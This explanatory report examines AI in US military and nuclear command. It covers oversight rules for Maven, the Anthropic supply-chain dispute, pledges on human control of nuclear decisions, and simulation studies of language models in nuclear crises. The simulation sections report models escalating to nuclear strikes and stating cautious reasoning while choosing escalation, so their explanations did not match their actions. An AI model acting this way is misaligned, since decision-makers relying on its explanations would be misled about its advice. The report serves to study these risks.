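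### What American rules require

Directive 3000.09 applies to a missile that selects its own target but not to decision support software such as Maven. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive to such software and, among other things, to name an accountable person for each engagement.

In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". The new term changes no existing regulation, according to Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.

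Congress has approached the problem by focusing on the models. Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 provides for a Cross-Functional Team for Artificial Intelligence Model Assessment and Oversight, which is to develop a standard framework for assessing them. The framework was not ready when Rosen and Anderson-Samways wrote their memo, after the war with Iran had begun. They urged the Pentagon to pay for more testing in the meantime. A good framework would help with validation, but an analyst would still have to check each day's intercepts.

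The same act classifies targeting and launch authorisation as "inherently governmental" functions, according to the article on SoylentNews. Like a human-in-the-loop rule, that classification does not specify what officials must check. The article also cites a Brennan Center report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth halved the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office. If so, the military was losing some of the people best placed to find Maven's faults while expanding its use of the system.

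### What the Anthropic dispute settled

In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to allow two uses: mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, because the government had relied on two different laws.

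In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic, finding that one designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. The court called the government's record "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. The majority wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

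By then, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed similar rulings before.

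So far the dispute has settled little about who is responsible for a model's reliability. The judges considered whether the government could exclude a company that restricts its product, but did not decide whether Claude's assessments were accurate enough for war or who must test them. The majority accepted that a developer shapes what its model does, but treated that influence as a danger to the Pentagon rather than a reason to hold the developer responsible for errors. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials told the court the ruling could discourage companies from building in safeguards at all.

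Removing Claude also makes checking harder, because analysts who have learned where one model tends to go wrong cannot assume that its replacement makes the same mistakes. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply models for classified networks, but when CSIS published its account, it was unclear which of these models, if any, would go into Maven.

If the developer is not answerable for Maven's outputs, the Pentagon office that runs Maven presumably is. That office became the Super Intelligence Office in the autumn of 2026, and its website now lists only its two most senior officials. In November an anonymous source told Vincent that Maven's programme director had left the post. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who, if anyone, had taken over.

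## AI in nuclear command: current uses, laws and pledges

US Strategic Command, which plans and runs American nuclear operations, is among the commands licensed to use Maven, but the licence does not show whether its staff use it for nuclear work. Public evidence about AI in nuclear command comes mostly from congressional testimony, expert workshops and political pledges. Governments have promised that people will decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, but have promised far less about the information those people receive.

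### The five functions of nuclear command

American doctrine divides nuclear command into five functions, listed in Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). Jack Shanahan is a retired Air Force lieutenant general who ran Project Maven and later the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The table's last column draws on the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarises an unclassified February 2025 workshop for 30 specialists.

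| Function | What it involves | What the workshop said about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Force management | Assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the forces | Maintenance and logistics are low-risk uses |
| Planning | Writing and revising plans for nuclear use | High risk; it would need a great deal of accurate data about the adversary |
| Situation monitoring | Collecting and assessing information on forces, targets and world events | Rule-based software already combines warning data from several command centres |
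| Decision-making | Assessing, reviewing and consulting on nuclear use | High risk, especially when AI predicts an adversary's behaviour |
| Force direction | Carrying out decisions to launch, stop or disable weapons | Launch authority should be off limits |

Participants also counted early warning among the low-stakes uses, which seems to understate the risk. They had in mind software that follows programmed rules, but an even simpler machine caused the false alarms of June 1980.

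They also drew a more useful distinction, between AI outputs that people have time to validate and outputs that support a rapid decision and that nobody can check. The second kind concerned them more. An escalation estimate could be either kind. As Shanahan points out, leaders might have days or weeks to consider using nuclear weapons, or only minutes if they are deciding whether to launch before incoming missiles land.

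### What Strategic Command has said

In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then the head of Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee that the command "will use AI/ML to enable and accelerate decision-making" (ML stands for machine learning). He added that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". This commitment makes humans accountable for mistakes but does not assign anyone to look for them beforehand.

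Shanahan quotes this testimony but also writes that there is no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. The Federation of American Scientists reports that AI is already present in early warning and signals processing. Much of this disagreement is probably about definitions, since the workshop counted rule-based software as AI. Cotton's plan is harder to reconcile with Shanahan's claim, unless Cotton meant AI that supplies information to the formal procedures without being part of them.

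Progress in bringing AI into American nuclear command seems to have been slow. The system has more than 200 separate programmes, and much of it is too old to run modern AI. Scharre and Depp (2026), two analysts of military technology, say that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The only nuclear use they mention as moving forward is cyber defence of the command network. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* also lists arsenal security, logistics and the modelling of conflict scenarios as American uses, but gives no source.

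Cyber defence software could influence a decision to use nuclear weapons. If it reported that an adversary had broken into the nuclear command network, officers might reasonably read the intrusion as preparation for an attack. Somebody would need to find out quickly whether a foreign government, a criminal or a software fault had caused the report.

The argument for using AI in decisions is largely that it saves time. Suppose a president would have 12 minutes to decide after a warning, and AI shortens the assessment before that by 4 minutes. The president then has 16 minutes, a third more, as long as nobody treats the faster assessment as a reason to decide sooner. Workshop participants thought AI could either give leaders more time or lead them to decide sooner. They also noted that governments could gain time in other ways, such as by changing doctrine. A president who had resolved in advance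 not to launch until warheads had landed would no longer face the 12-minute deadline, though the attack might destroy some land-based weapons.

### Who advises the president

The president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons and does not need anyone's agreement. In a crisis he would normally confer with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the commander of Strategic Command, while officers at the National Military Command Center reported what the sensors showed. Any of them could object but could not veto the order.

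Strategic Command would have more than one role in that conversation. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, the nominee said the command has six responsibilities, including nuclear operations and nuclear command, control and communications. Its staff are therefore better placed than most to know when a system is malfunctioning. But they would also be checking their own command's tools and plans, an arrangement Odom objected to after the false alarms.

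No public document appears to name a person who must verify AI-derived analysis before it reaches the president. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop knew of no agreed American guidance on where AI belongs in nuclear command, and no process or metrics for judging proposals to add more of it. Classified procedures may assign the job to someone, but outsiders cannot tell whether that person would have access to the original evidence or could delay a briefing.

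The participants disagreed about how leaders would respond to AI advice. Some expected national leaders, who tend to be older, to distrust it. Others said leaders often accept AI more readily than the people working below them. If the second group is right, junior analysts will need a reliable way to get their doubts to the leader, who may not think to ask.

### Russia, China, Britain and France

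The best-known case of automation in nuclear command is the Soviet Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, which monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack. If it could not reach the top leadership, it could automatically pass launch authority to a lower-ranking operator, according to Fakti.bg's *Армагедон на автопилот*, a Bulgarian summary of an article by political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz.

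Perimeter kept a human in the loop, so it could satisfy a rule that only people may launch. But the operator had authority to launch only if an attack had taken place and the leaders were dead or cut off. An operator in a bunker would probably have had few ways to verify either condition.

Much less is public about what Russia does now. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former American officials, includes the argument that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not. This is presumably because Russia has more reason to fear losing its leaders in a first strike. By early 2025, Russia was the only one of the five official nuclear powers not to have joined a political statement that people should control nuclear decisions.

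China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He was describing the armed forces in general, so his account may not apply to China's nuclear forces. Liao fears that commanders under wartime pressure will rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make.

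Britain and France have pledged human control but say little in public about AI in their own nuclear command. Perimeter was designed for an attack that kills the country's leaders. Britain prepares for the same situation with a handwritten letter from the prime minister, locked in a safe aboard each missile submarine.

Secrecy increases these risks. Participants in the workshop worried that governments might assume the worst about a rival, for example that it had connected its warning system to automated launch. If the rival had no such link, their escalation estimates would be too high.

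### How AI can reach nuclear decisions indirectly

Shanahan thinks automated launch is the easier danger to handle, because governments understand it and can forbid it. He is more concerned about AI in the systems around nuclear command, such as intelligence sensors, conventional weapons, information networks and planning software. These all influence what leaders believe about a crisis, and the leaders may not know that AI was involved.

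In a hypothetical case, computer vision labels some vehicles in a satellite image as mobile missile launchers leaving their base. An analyst at a regional headquarters asks a language model to summarise the week's images and intercepts, and the summary includes the claim that the adversary is dispersing its nuclear forces. An intelligence agency cites the summary in an assessment. Planners at Strategic Command read the assessment and revise the options for the president, who hears only that the intelligence community believes the adversary is dispersing. None of this software belongs to nuclear command, so a rule confined to nuclear command would not cover it.

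The false report about the Chinese ship went through the first part of this sequence before officials caught it. Shanahan also expects adversaries to plant faked recordings of leaders or disinformation designed to manipulate the indicators that analysts watch.

A false assessment can do damage even when the missile warning system works normally, because it raises the starting estimate that officers bring to any later alarm. Officers could test the sensor thoroughly and find nothing wrong, because the mistake is in another agency's figure.

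AI could also make a first strike look more feasible than it is. Shanahan warns that a state would lose confidence in its ability to retaliate if a rival could reliably track its submarines and mobile launchers. But the rival could still miss some of them. If software locates each of ten submarines with 95% reliability and its errors are independent, the chance that it locates all ten correctly is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A leader who considered only the 95% figure would badly underestimate the risk of retaliation, since one surviving submarine can carry dozens of warheads.

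Some false information may bypass the staff. *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?*, on the Bulgarian site Dnes.bg, summarises a *Foreign Affairs* article by Erin Dumbacher, who is concerned about deepfakes, convincing fake recordings made with AI. In 2022 one showed Ukraine's president telling his people to lay down their arms. Dumbacher notes that President Trump sees deepfakes on his phone and sometimes reposts them. An adviser who had verified the official briefing might not know what else the president had watched.

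Some of this danger predates AI. The KGB sent newspaper stories to Moscow as urgent intelligence, and Shanahan accepts that some of AI's gradual effects may differ little from those of earlier technology. He gives no example of AI-shaped intelligence misleading a nuclear decision-maker, so his argument is a forecast by someone with long experience of these systems. The main difference with AI is that many offices can now use the same model, so their reports may agree only because they share its mistakes.

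In 2025 Shanahan judged even the most advanced language models too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Models have improved since then, but even with a more accurate model, the president's advisers would not know which parts of a briefing it had written unless someone told them, so he wants such use disclosed.

### What the laws and pledges cover

Most of the commitments concern the decision to launch. The table compares them in order of date.

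| Commitment | The launch decision | The information behind it |
|---|---|---|
| US–British–French pledge, 2022 | Covered | Covered where it is "critical" |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Covered | Not mentioned |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 | Covered | Not covered |
| UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Covered | Probably covered in part |
| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | Covered if nuclear use counts as a "major" military action | Not mentioned |

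The 2022 pledge has the widest wording. In a paper for a review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the three governments promised to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. "Executing" covers the steps from the president's order to the launch, and "informing" covers the steps before the order, which on a natural reading include an escalation estimate that the president relies on.

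Governments could still keep the promise while checking very little. They did not define "critical", so an intelligence office could decide that its weekly summary was only background. Someone who read and forwarded an AI summary would arguably meet the requirement for human involvement. Shanahan observes that the pledge also does not mention AI, though this may be an advantage because the pledge then also covers older software.

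The United States nearly asked other countries to accept the same standard. An early draft of its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy advised governments to keep human control over actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. The final version does not mention nuclear weapons, and Shanahan does not say why.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). It was the first time China had publicly agreed to this with the United States, and Scharre and Depp call it a valuable first step. But the statement covers only who makes the decision, not whether the information behind it is reliable, so a president who ordered a launch because of a false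 AI assessment would still have complied with it.

Section 1638 is a US law that states policy but does not create a procedure. In it, Congress declared that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards and named three areas of concern: the functioning of weapons systems, the validation of communications from command authorities, and the principle that carrying out the president's decision requires "positive human actions". Validation here means confirming that an order sent from the president to the forces is genuine, so it does not cover escalation estimates, which go to the president. An AI-written assessment could mislead the president without affecting any of the three areas, and the section does not make anyone responsible for catching such an assessment.

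Resolution 80/23 seems to go further. According to Pravda.Ru, the General Assembly called for exclusive human control over nuclear command systems and said that AI must not start a strike on its own. Command systems include warning and communications, so the resolution covers at least some of the information behind a decision. Intelligence from a conventional headquarters would probably still fall outside it. Pravda.Ru wrongly describes the resolution as a prohibition, since General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations. Its practical effect is also limited because no nuclear-armed state supported it.

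Dumbacher argues for extending human control to early warning as long as AI systems invent facts and people can fake evidence. Her proposal would cover only part of "informing", and officials would find it easier to apply because the warning system has known equipment and staff.

### The talks of November 2026

At a meeting in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Chinese account of the meeting said that "AI must be kept under human control". War on the Rocks notes that the arrangements had no means of enforcement or verification and describes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other.

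Before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that November, the *South China Morning Post* reported that the United States, China and Russia were discussing an agreement on human control over nuclear decisions, according to Pravda.Ru. On 19 November the three presidents issued a joint declaration. They repeated that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date for it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The reported terms include no commitment on AI. Putin said that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply with it.

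The result on AI came from Trump's separate meeting with Xi. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it most fully in a television interview, saying the two had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" ("SI" is the administration's term for AI). He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

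Bessent's version covers more kinds of military action than the 2024 statement but sets a weaker requirement for human involvement. The leaders spoke of human control in 2024, while Bessent spoke in 2026 of humans being "involved". Taken literally, his first sentence allows AI to make a decision as long as a person takes part. He was probably speaking loosely, but we can't know without an agreed text. He did not mention nuclear weapons or the analysis behind a decision, and he did not suggest that the new understanding replaced the one from 2024.

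China's state news agency Xinhua said Xi had urged the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump announced "joint guardrails" on his return, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details on what they would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

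### Why nuclear states resist broader wording

According to Pravda.Ru, the nuclear-armed states said they objected to resolution 80/23 because its vague language could restrict military development. This concern is reasonable because almost any sensor or database could inform a nuclear decision. But the narrower pledges are also vague, and the Federation of American Scientists found no agreed understanding of what human control means in practice, even among states that had promised it. Governments could define the terms if they wanted to, and the United States, Britain and France had already accepted the broader principle in 2022.

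Early-warning systems are already partly automated, as Agahi notes, and governments may also worry that a strict ban on AI in the information behind a decision could make some of them unlawful. A requirement for human control would let officers keep their software if someone had to check its output against the sensor readings, as American crews learned to do after 1980.

Some uses of AI could make war less likely. Shanahan lists better early warning, more consistent tracking of an adversary's forces, and tools for monitoring arms control agreements. A government that expects these benefits will hesitate to give them up in an agreement. The workshop's reply was that AI should be compared with other remedies, such as simpler technical upgrades or a change of doctrine, before anyone installs it. Nobody had yet made that comparison to test the claim that AI gives leaders more time.

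Automation may also make nuclear threats more convincing, a benefit that governments would rather not discuss. Schwartz and Horowitz presented British members of parliament and the public with a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens nuclear attack if NATO intervenes. The threat seemed more convincing when an automated system would carry it out. A state that hoped to make such a threat would resist even a rule that covered only the launch decision.

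Politics and priorities also matter. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, although he has agreed to guardrails with Xi. China has long refused three-way talks with the United States and Russia on reducing nuclear arms because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control in Biden's White House, told ChinaTalk that nuclear officials tended to ask why they should take up AI when they had so many other problems, including costly and delayed weapons programmes.

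Verification between states is a more serious difficulty, because satellites can count missile silos but cannot show which software wrote an intelligence summary. Outsiders also cannot confirm that a person in Beijing or Washington controls the launch decision. If governments can accept an unverifiable promise about launch decisions, the lack of verification alone is not a reason to reject a promise about how intelligence is produced.

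Pravda.Ru describes a proposal, which inspectors might be able to examine, to physically separate launch systems from networks that run analytical AI. Intelligence would reach command centres only through data diodes, devices that let data pass in one direction, and a human operator would have to be present. This would make it much harder for an intruder or a faulty program to reach the launch controls. A false assessment could still pass through the diode, so protection against one would depend on what the operator had to check before letting it in.

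## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Analysts who let a language model write part of a crisis assessment need to know how such models handle a crisis that could turn nuclear. Researchers have no recent real cases to test them on, so they use games, in which a model plays a national leader, and large sets of questions, in which it recommends an action.

### The first experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had models run eight invented countries at once. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, Claude 2 and Llama-2, according to a policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. Most models escalated, some got into arms races, and in rare cases the game ended in nuclear use. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern, so an observer would have had little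 warning.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a two-move game about a crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The experts and models agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. On the rest, the models could be more aggressive, depending on the model and on whether it wrote out a discussion among the players or just stated the team's decision. The models also failed to reflect differences in the players' backgrounds, so a staff could not rely on one to imitate a particular cautious or reckless opponent.

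Those models are now obsolete. Later studies have used newer ones, along with longer games, real countries and repeated runs of the same question.

### Payne's tournament

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, is the best-known later study. In it, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. State Alpha had 1,944 nuclear warheads to State Beta's 347, but Beta had a far larger army. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

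On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention, and then chose an action. The action did not have to match the announced intention. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 options. The models read the options' descriptions but not their numerical values.

| Options | Value | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 8 concessions | −95 to −5 | Surrender, withdrawal, a symbolic gesture |
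| 1 neutral | 0 | Return to pre-crisis positions |
| 11 non-nuclear | 3 to 100 | Protests, sanctions, all-out conventional war |
| 4 nuclear signals | 125 to 350 | Moving weapons forward, a test explosion |
| 3 nuclear strikes | 450 to 725 | A strike on a military target |
| 2 strategic threats | 850 and 950 | Targeting cities and demanding surrender |
| 1 strategic war | 1000 | Destroying the capital and other cities |

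The side that chose the higher value gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. Strategic threats gained less territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon. A nuclear-level choice also had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming an action one to three steps higher, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

### What happened in 95% of the games

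Press accounts differ on whether the models launched nuclear strikes in 95% of the games or only threatened to. Payne's paper gives 95% (20 of the 21 games) for both strikes and threats, and both figures are consistent with his separate results for each model.

The three models made 42 appearances across 21 games, counting both sides when a model played itself. Models reached at least the first nuclear signal in 41 appearances, so both sides did so in 20 games. They reached 450 or higher, the range that Payne labels tactical use, in 32 appearances. At least one side reached that range in every game except GPT-5.2 against itself, where neither side went beyond 125.

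The label "tactical use" is slightly misleading because that range also includes the threats at 850 and 950. Payne mentions three strategic threats made before either side had used a nuclear weapon. If he counted every such threat, at most three of the 20 games contained only threats, so nuclear strikes took place in at least 17 of the 21 games (81%). Some of those strikes may have been accidental.

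King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the 95% figure one meaning in its headline and the other in a quotation from Payne. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* reports both meanings, but wrongly attributes Gemini's 79% rate of tactical strikes to GPT-5.2. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* reports battlefield nuclear use in about 75% of games. That is close to 76%, the average of the three models' rates, so the writer may have averaged those rates instead of counting games.

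Live Science is also wrong that no model chose all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it once. All-out war occurred in two other cases, where GPT-5.2 chose 725 and 950 and accidents raised both choices to 1000, the value for all-out nuclear war.

### The effect of a deadline

Nine games had no deadline other than a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by then, the side with more territory won. The wins below exclude games that models played against themselves.

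| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Appearances reaching 450 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 12 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 9 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 11 of 14 |

GPT-5.2 changed the most when given a deadline. It reached 450 in one of six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. In a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn, wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", and won with a limited nuclear strike.

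However, the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories. In one, the leader was told that survival required "decisive nuclear action" before the enemy could strike. In another, the regime was threatened with destruction and the leader was advised that all options must be considered. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the time limit from that of the rest of the scenario. GPT-5.2's opponents differed too. Three of its four games against other models without a deadline were against Claude, which won all three.

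It is therefore uncertain how much the deadline itself mattered. Still, a testing office that had tried GPT-5.2 only in the slower scenarios would have approved it as restrained. A headquarters would then have been most likely to consult it in an emergency, when it might behave quite differently.

### Asking the same question again

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues at CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, tested eight models with questions instead of a game. The models included GPT-5.2, newer versions of Claude and Gemini, and four Chinese models. In 76 escalation scenarios, each model advised a nuclear-armed country and picked one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The researchers asked every question five times and shuffled the options each time.

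Models gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation questions, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of the questions, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. One cause was probably the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's answers are. The researchers set it to 1, and a lower setting would usually give more consistent answers.

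An analyst who asks a question only once can easily miss that a model sometimes recommends a nuclear threat. If it does so in 20% of its answers to that question, a single answer will omit the recommendation four times out of five, and five answers will all omit it about a third of the time.

The models also gave different countries different advice in the same situation, recommending nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers for North Korea but about 10% for the United States. This may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear policies. Of the answers for China that the researchers examined, a quarter cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. A checker would still want to know whether the advice depended on current evidence about the country or on the country's reputation in the training data.

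Wording had a smaller effect. When the researchers added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike, DeepSeek's rate of recommending nuclear options rose by 8.3 percentage points, GPT-5.2's by 4.2 and GLM's by 4.1. The other five models showed no significant increase.

Multiple-choice questions may hide some variation in models' recommendations. Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) let models answer in their own words in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, and found that rewording a question or just repeating it could change the recommendation. Touchent (2026) found in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese rather than English. Allied staffs working in different languages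 could therefore get different advice from the same model about the same crisis.

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple, non-technical interventions substantially reduced escalation. This is encouraging, but the test measures restraint rather than accuracy, so a model that always recommended waiting would do very well.

### Reasons and forecasts

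Even a good explanation from a language model may have little to do with how the model reached its answer, though fluent explanations can make its recommendations seem easier to check than a KGB score or a Raven Sentry percentage. Payne tried to tie the models' explanations more closely to their decisions by having each model write its assessment and forecast before it chose an action. He found some evidence that this worked. For instance, Claude's written reasoning favored stopping at the threat to destroy cities, and it never went further.

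In other results, however, the models' stated reasoning did not predict their actions. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 often explained correctly that its restraint was losing the game, then chose restraint again. Claude once wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", which would have led an officer who saw only that sentence to expect caution, but it moved to a strategic nuclear threat on the same turn.

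A checker can test a model's explanation by changing the fact it depends on. If a model recommends a strike because missile launchers have left their base, the checker can tell it the launchers are still there and ask again several times. If the recommendation stays the same, the launchers' departure was probably not the real reason for it. This tests only the model's reasoning, so someone still has to find out where the launchers are.

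Payne's models also forecast their opponent's choice on every turn, and these forecasts are closer to escalation estimates than the models' actions are. Claude's forecast was within 50 points of the opponent's actual choice 66% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2 and 51% for Gemini. However, 50 points is a wide margin at the lower end of the ladder, where it separates limited sanctions from a ground advance.

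The averages also don't show which forecasts were wrong at decisive moments. Near the end of one game, Gemini forecast that GPT-5.2 would launch an all-out conventional attack, reasoning that GPT-5.2 had often threatened more than it did and that Gemini's nuclear superiority would deter it. GPT-5.2 instead chose a campaign of nuclear strikes. Its earlier behaviour had been a good guide to its actions until the deadline approached. For each model, between 6% and 11% of forecasts were at least 200 points too low.

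The models also had trouble with accidents, which affected 46 turns. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the instructions suggested considering this. The opponent usually took the accident as evidence of aggression. The game gave it no direct way to tell that the escalation was accidental, but real staffs face the same difficulty. An estimate that leaves out the possibility of an accident will tend to overstate hostile intent.

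### When a second model helps

A cautious analyst might check one model's estimate against a second model's. As with missile sensors, this helps only to the extent that the two make different mistakes. In the invented example in the table below, both models answer 100 yes-or-no questions about whether an adversary will escalate, and each is right 80 times.

| | Mistakes independent | Mistakes mostly shared |
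|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 75 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 15 |
| They disagree | 32 | 10 |
| Chance that an agreed answer is right | 94% | 83% |

When two models make independent mistakes, their agreement raises the chance that their answer is correct from 80% to 94%. Models that mostly share the same mistakes agree far more often, but their agreement raises that chance only to 83%. An analyst who took frequent agreement as a sign of quality would therefore trust the less useful pair more.

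There are good reasons to expect different models to make the same mistakes. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) points out that models learn from published work on nuclear strategy, much of which is about threats and resolve. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while their more cautious private discussions stay out of the training data. Panda and Reddie offer this as a plausible but unproven explanation. If they are right, models from competing companies may overestimate the same danger.

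Jensen and colleagues found that 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models had significantly different patterns of answers on escalation. No pair differed significantly on whether a country should build nuclear weapons, because every model recommended against it at least 99% of the time. DeepSeek and GLM were the most alike on escalation but far apart on arms control, so a model that gives a useful second opinion on one subject may add little on another.

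These comparisons cannot show whether the models' mistakes are independent, because the questions have no agreed correct answers. Two models could recommend nuclear threats at different rates and still be wrong about the same crises.

Disagreement between two models is more useful than agreement, because the checker then knows that at least one answer needs a closer look. But a single difference may only reflect randomness, since the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. The checker should run each model several times before treating the difference as meaningful.

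### What carries over to real command

Payne's models played leaders, whereas military staffs use models as advisers. He accepts that nobody proposes letting models make nuclear decisions, but argues in *Shall we play a game?* (2026) that their behaviour matters as they begin to support human strategists. Jensen and colleagues asked models questions closer to that advisory role. Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, but the models recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

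The length of the games explains part of the gap with Payne's results. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, which gave the two sides about 32 choices. If each choice had a 2% chance of leading to nuclear use, about 48% of games would include at least one nuclear strike. That is still well below his result, so the rules, the scenarios or the models must account for the rest.

The rules are a likely cause, because they rewarded whichever side escalated further. No model chose any of the eight concessions, which Payne finds "somewhat alarming". But a model that conceded to an opponent standing firm would have lost territory, and the game offered no negotiated settlement in return. In response to the charge that his Cold War setting determined the results, Payne points out that the three models behaved very differently in it. This supports his findings about how the models differ, but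 a habit all three shared could still have come from the rules.

Human players might have escalated under the same rules, but neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people do the same task. Payne compares his models with real leaders since 1945, who knew that their decisions could kill millions. People playing a game would be a fairer comparison. Panda and Reddie say that, anecdotally, human war games also overstate the willingness to use nuclear weapons. They think a game between models provides evidence about models but little evidence about how people would fight a nuclear war.

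The available human comparisons cannot show what a president's advisers would do with twelve minutes left. The experts in Lamparth and colleagues' study had no nuclear options, and *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compares models with American university students who had received a short presentation about the countries they would represent.

These objections make Payne's 95% a poor estimate of what AI advice would do in a real crisis. They weaken the evidence of inconsistency much less, because that evidence comes from comparing a model with itself. If the same model, given the same facts, recommends a nuclear threat on one run and no escalation on the next, its advice is unreliable whatever a human player would have done.

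A checker can test for this problem in a real headquarters by running the staff's question several times, removing the deadline, and replacing the countries' names. Changes in the answer would show which parts of the wording it depends on, though some changes might be justified. The checker would need the exact question and access to the same version of the model, and a short briefing normally provides neither.

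A consistent answer can still be wrong or dangerous. In tests of eight models by Jensen and colleagues, Gemini was the most consistent on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

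## Experiments on whether officers trust machine advice too much

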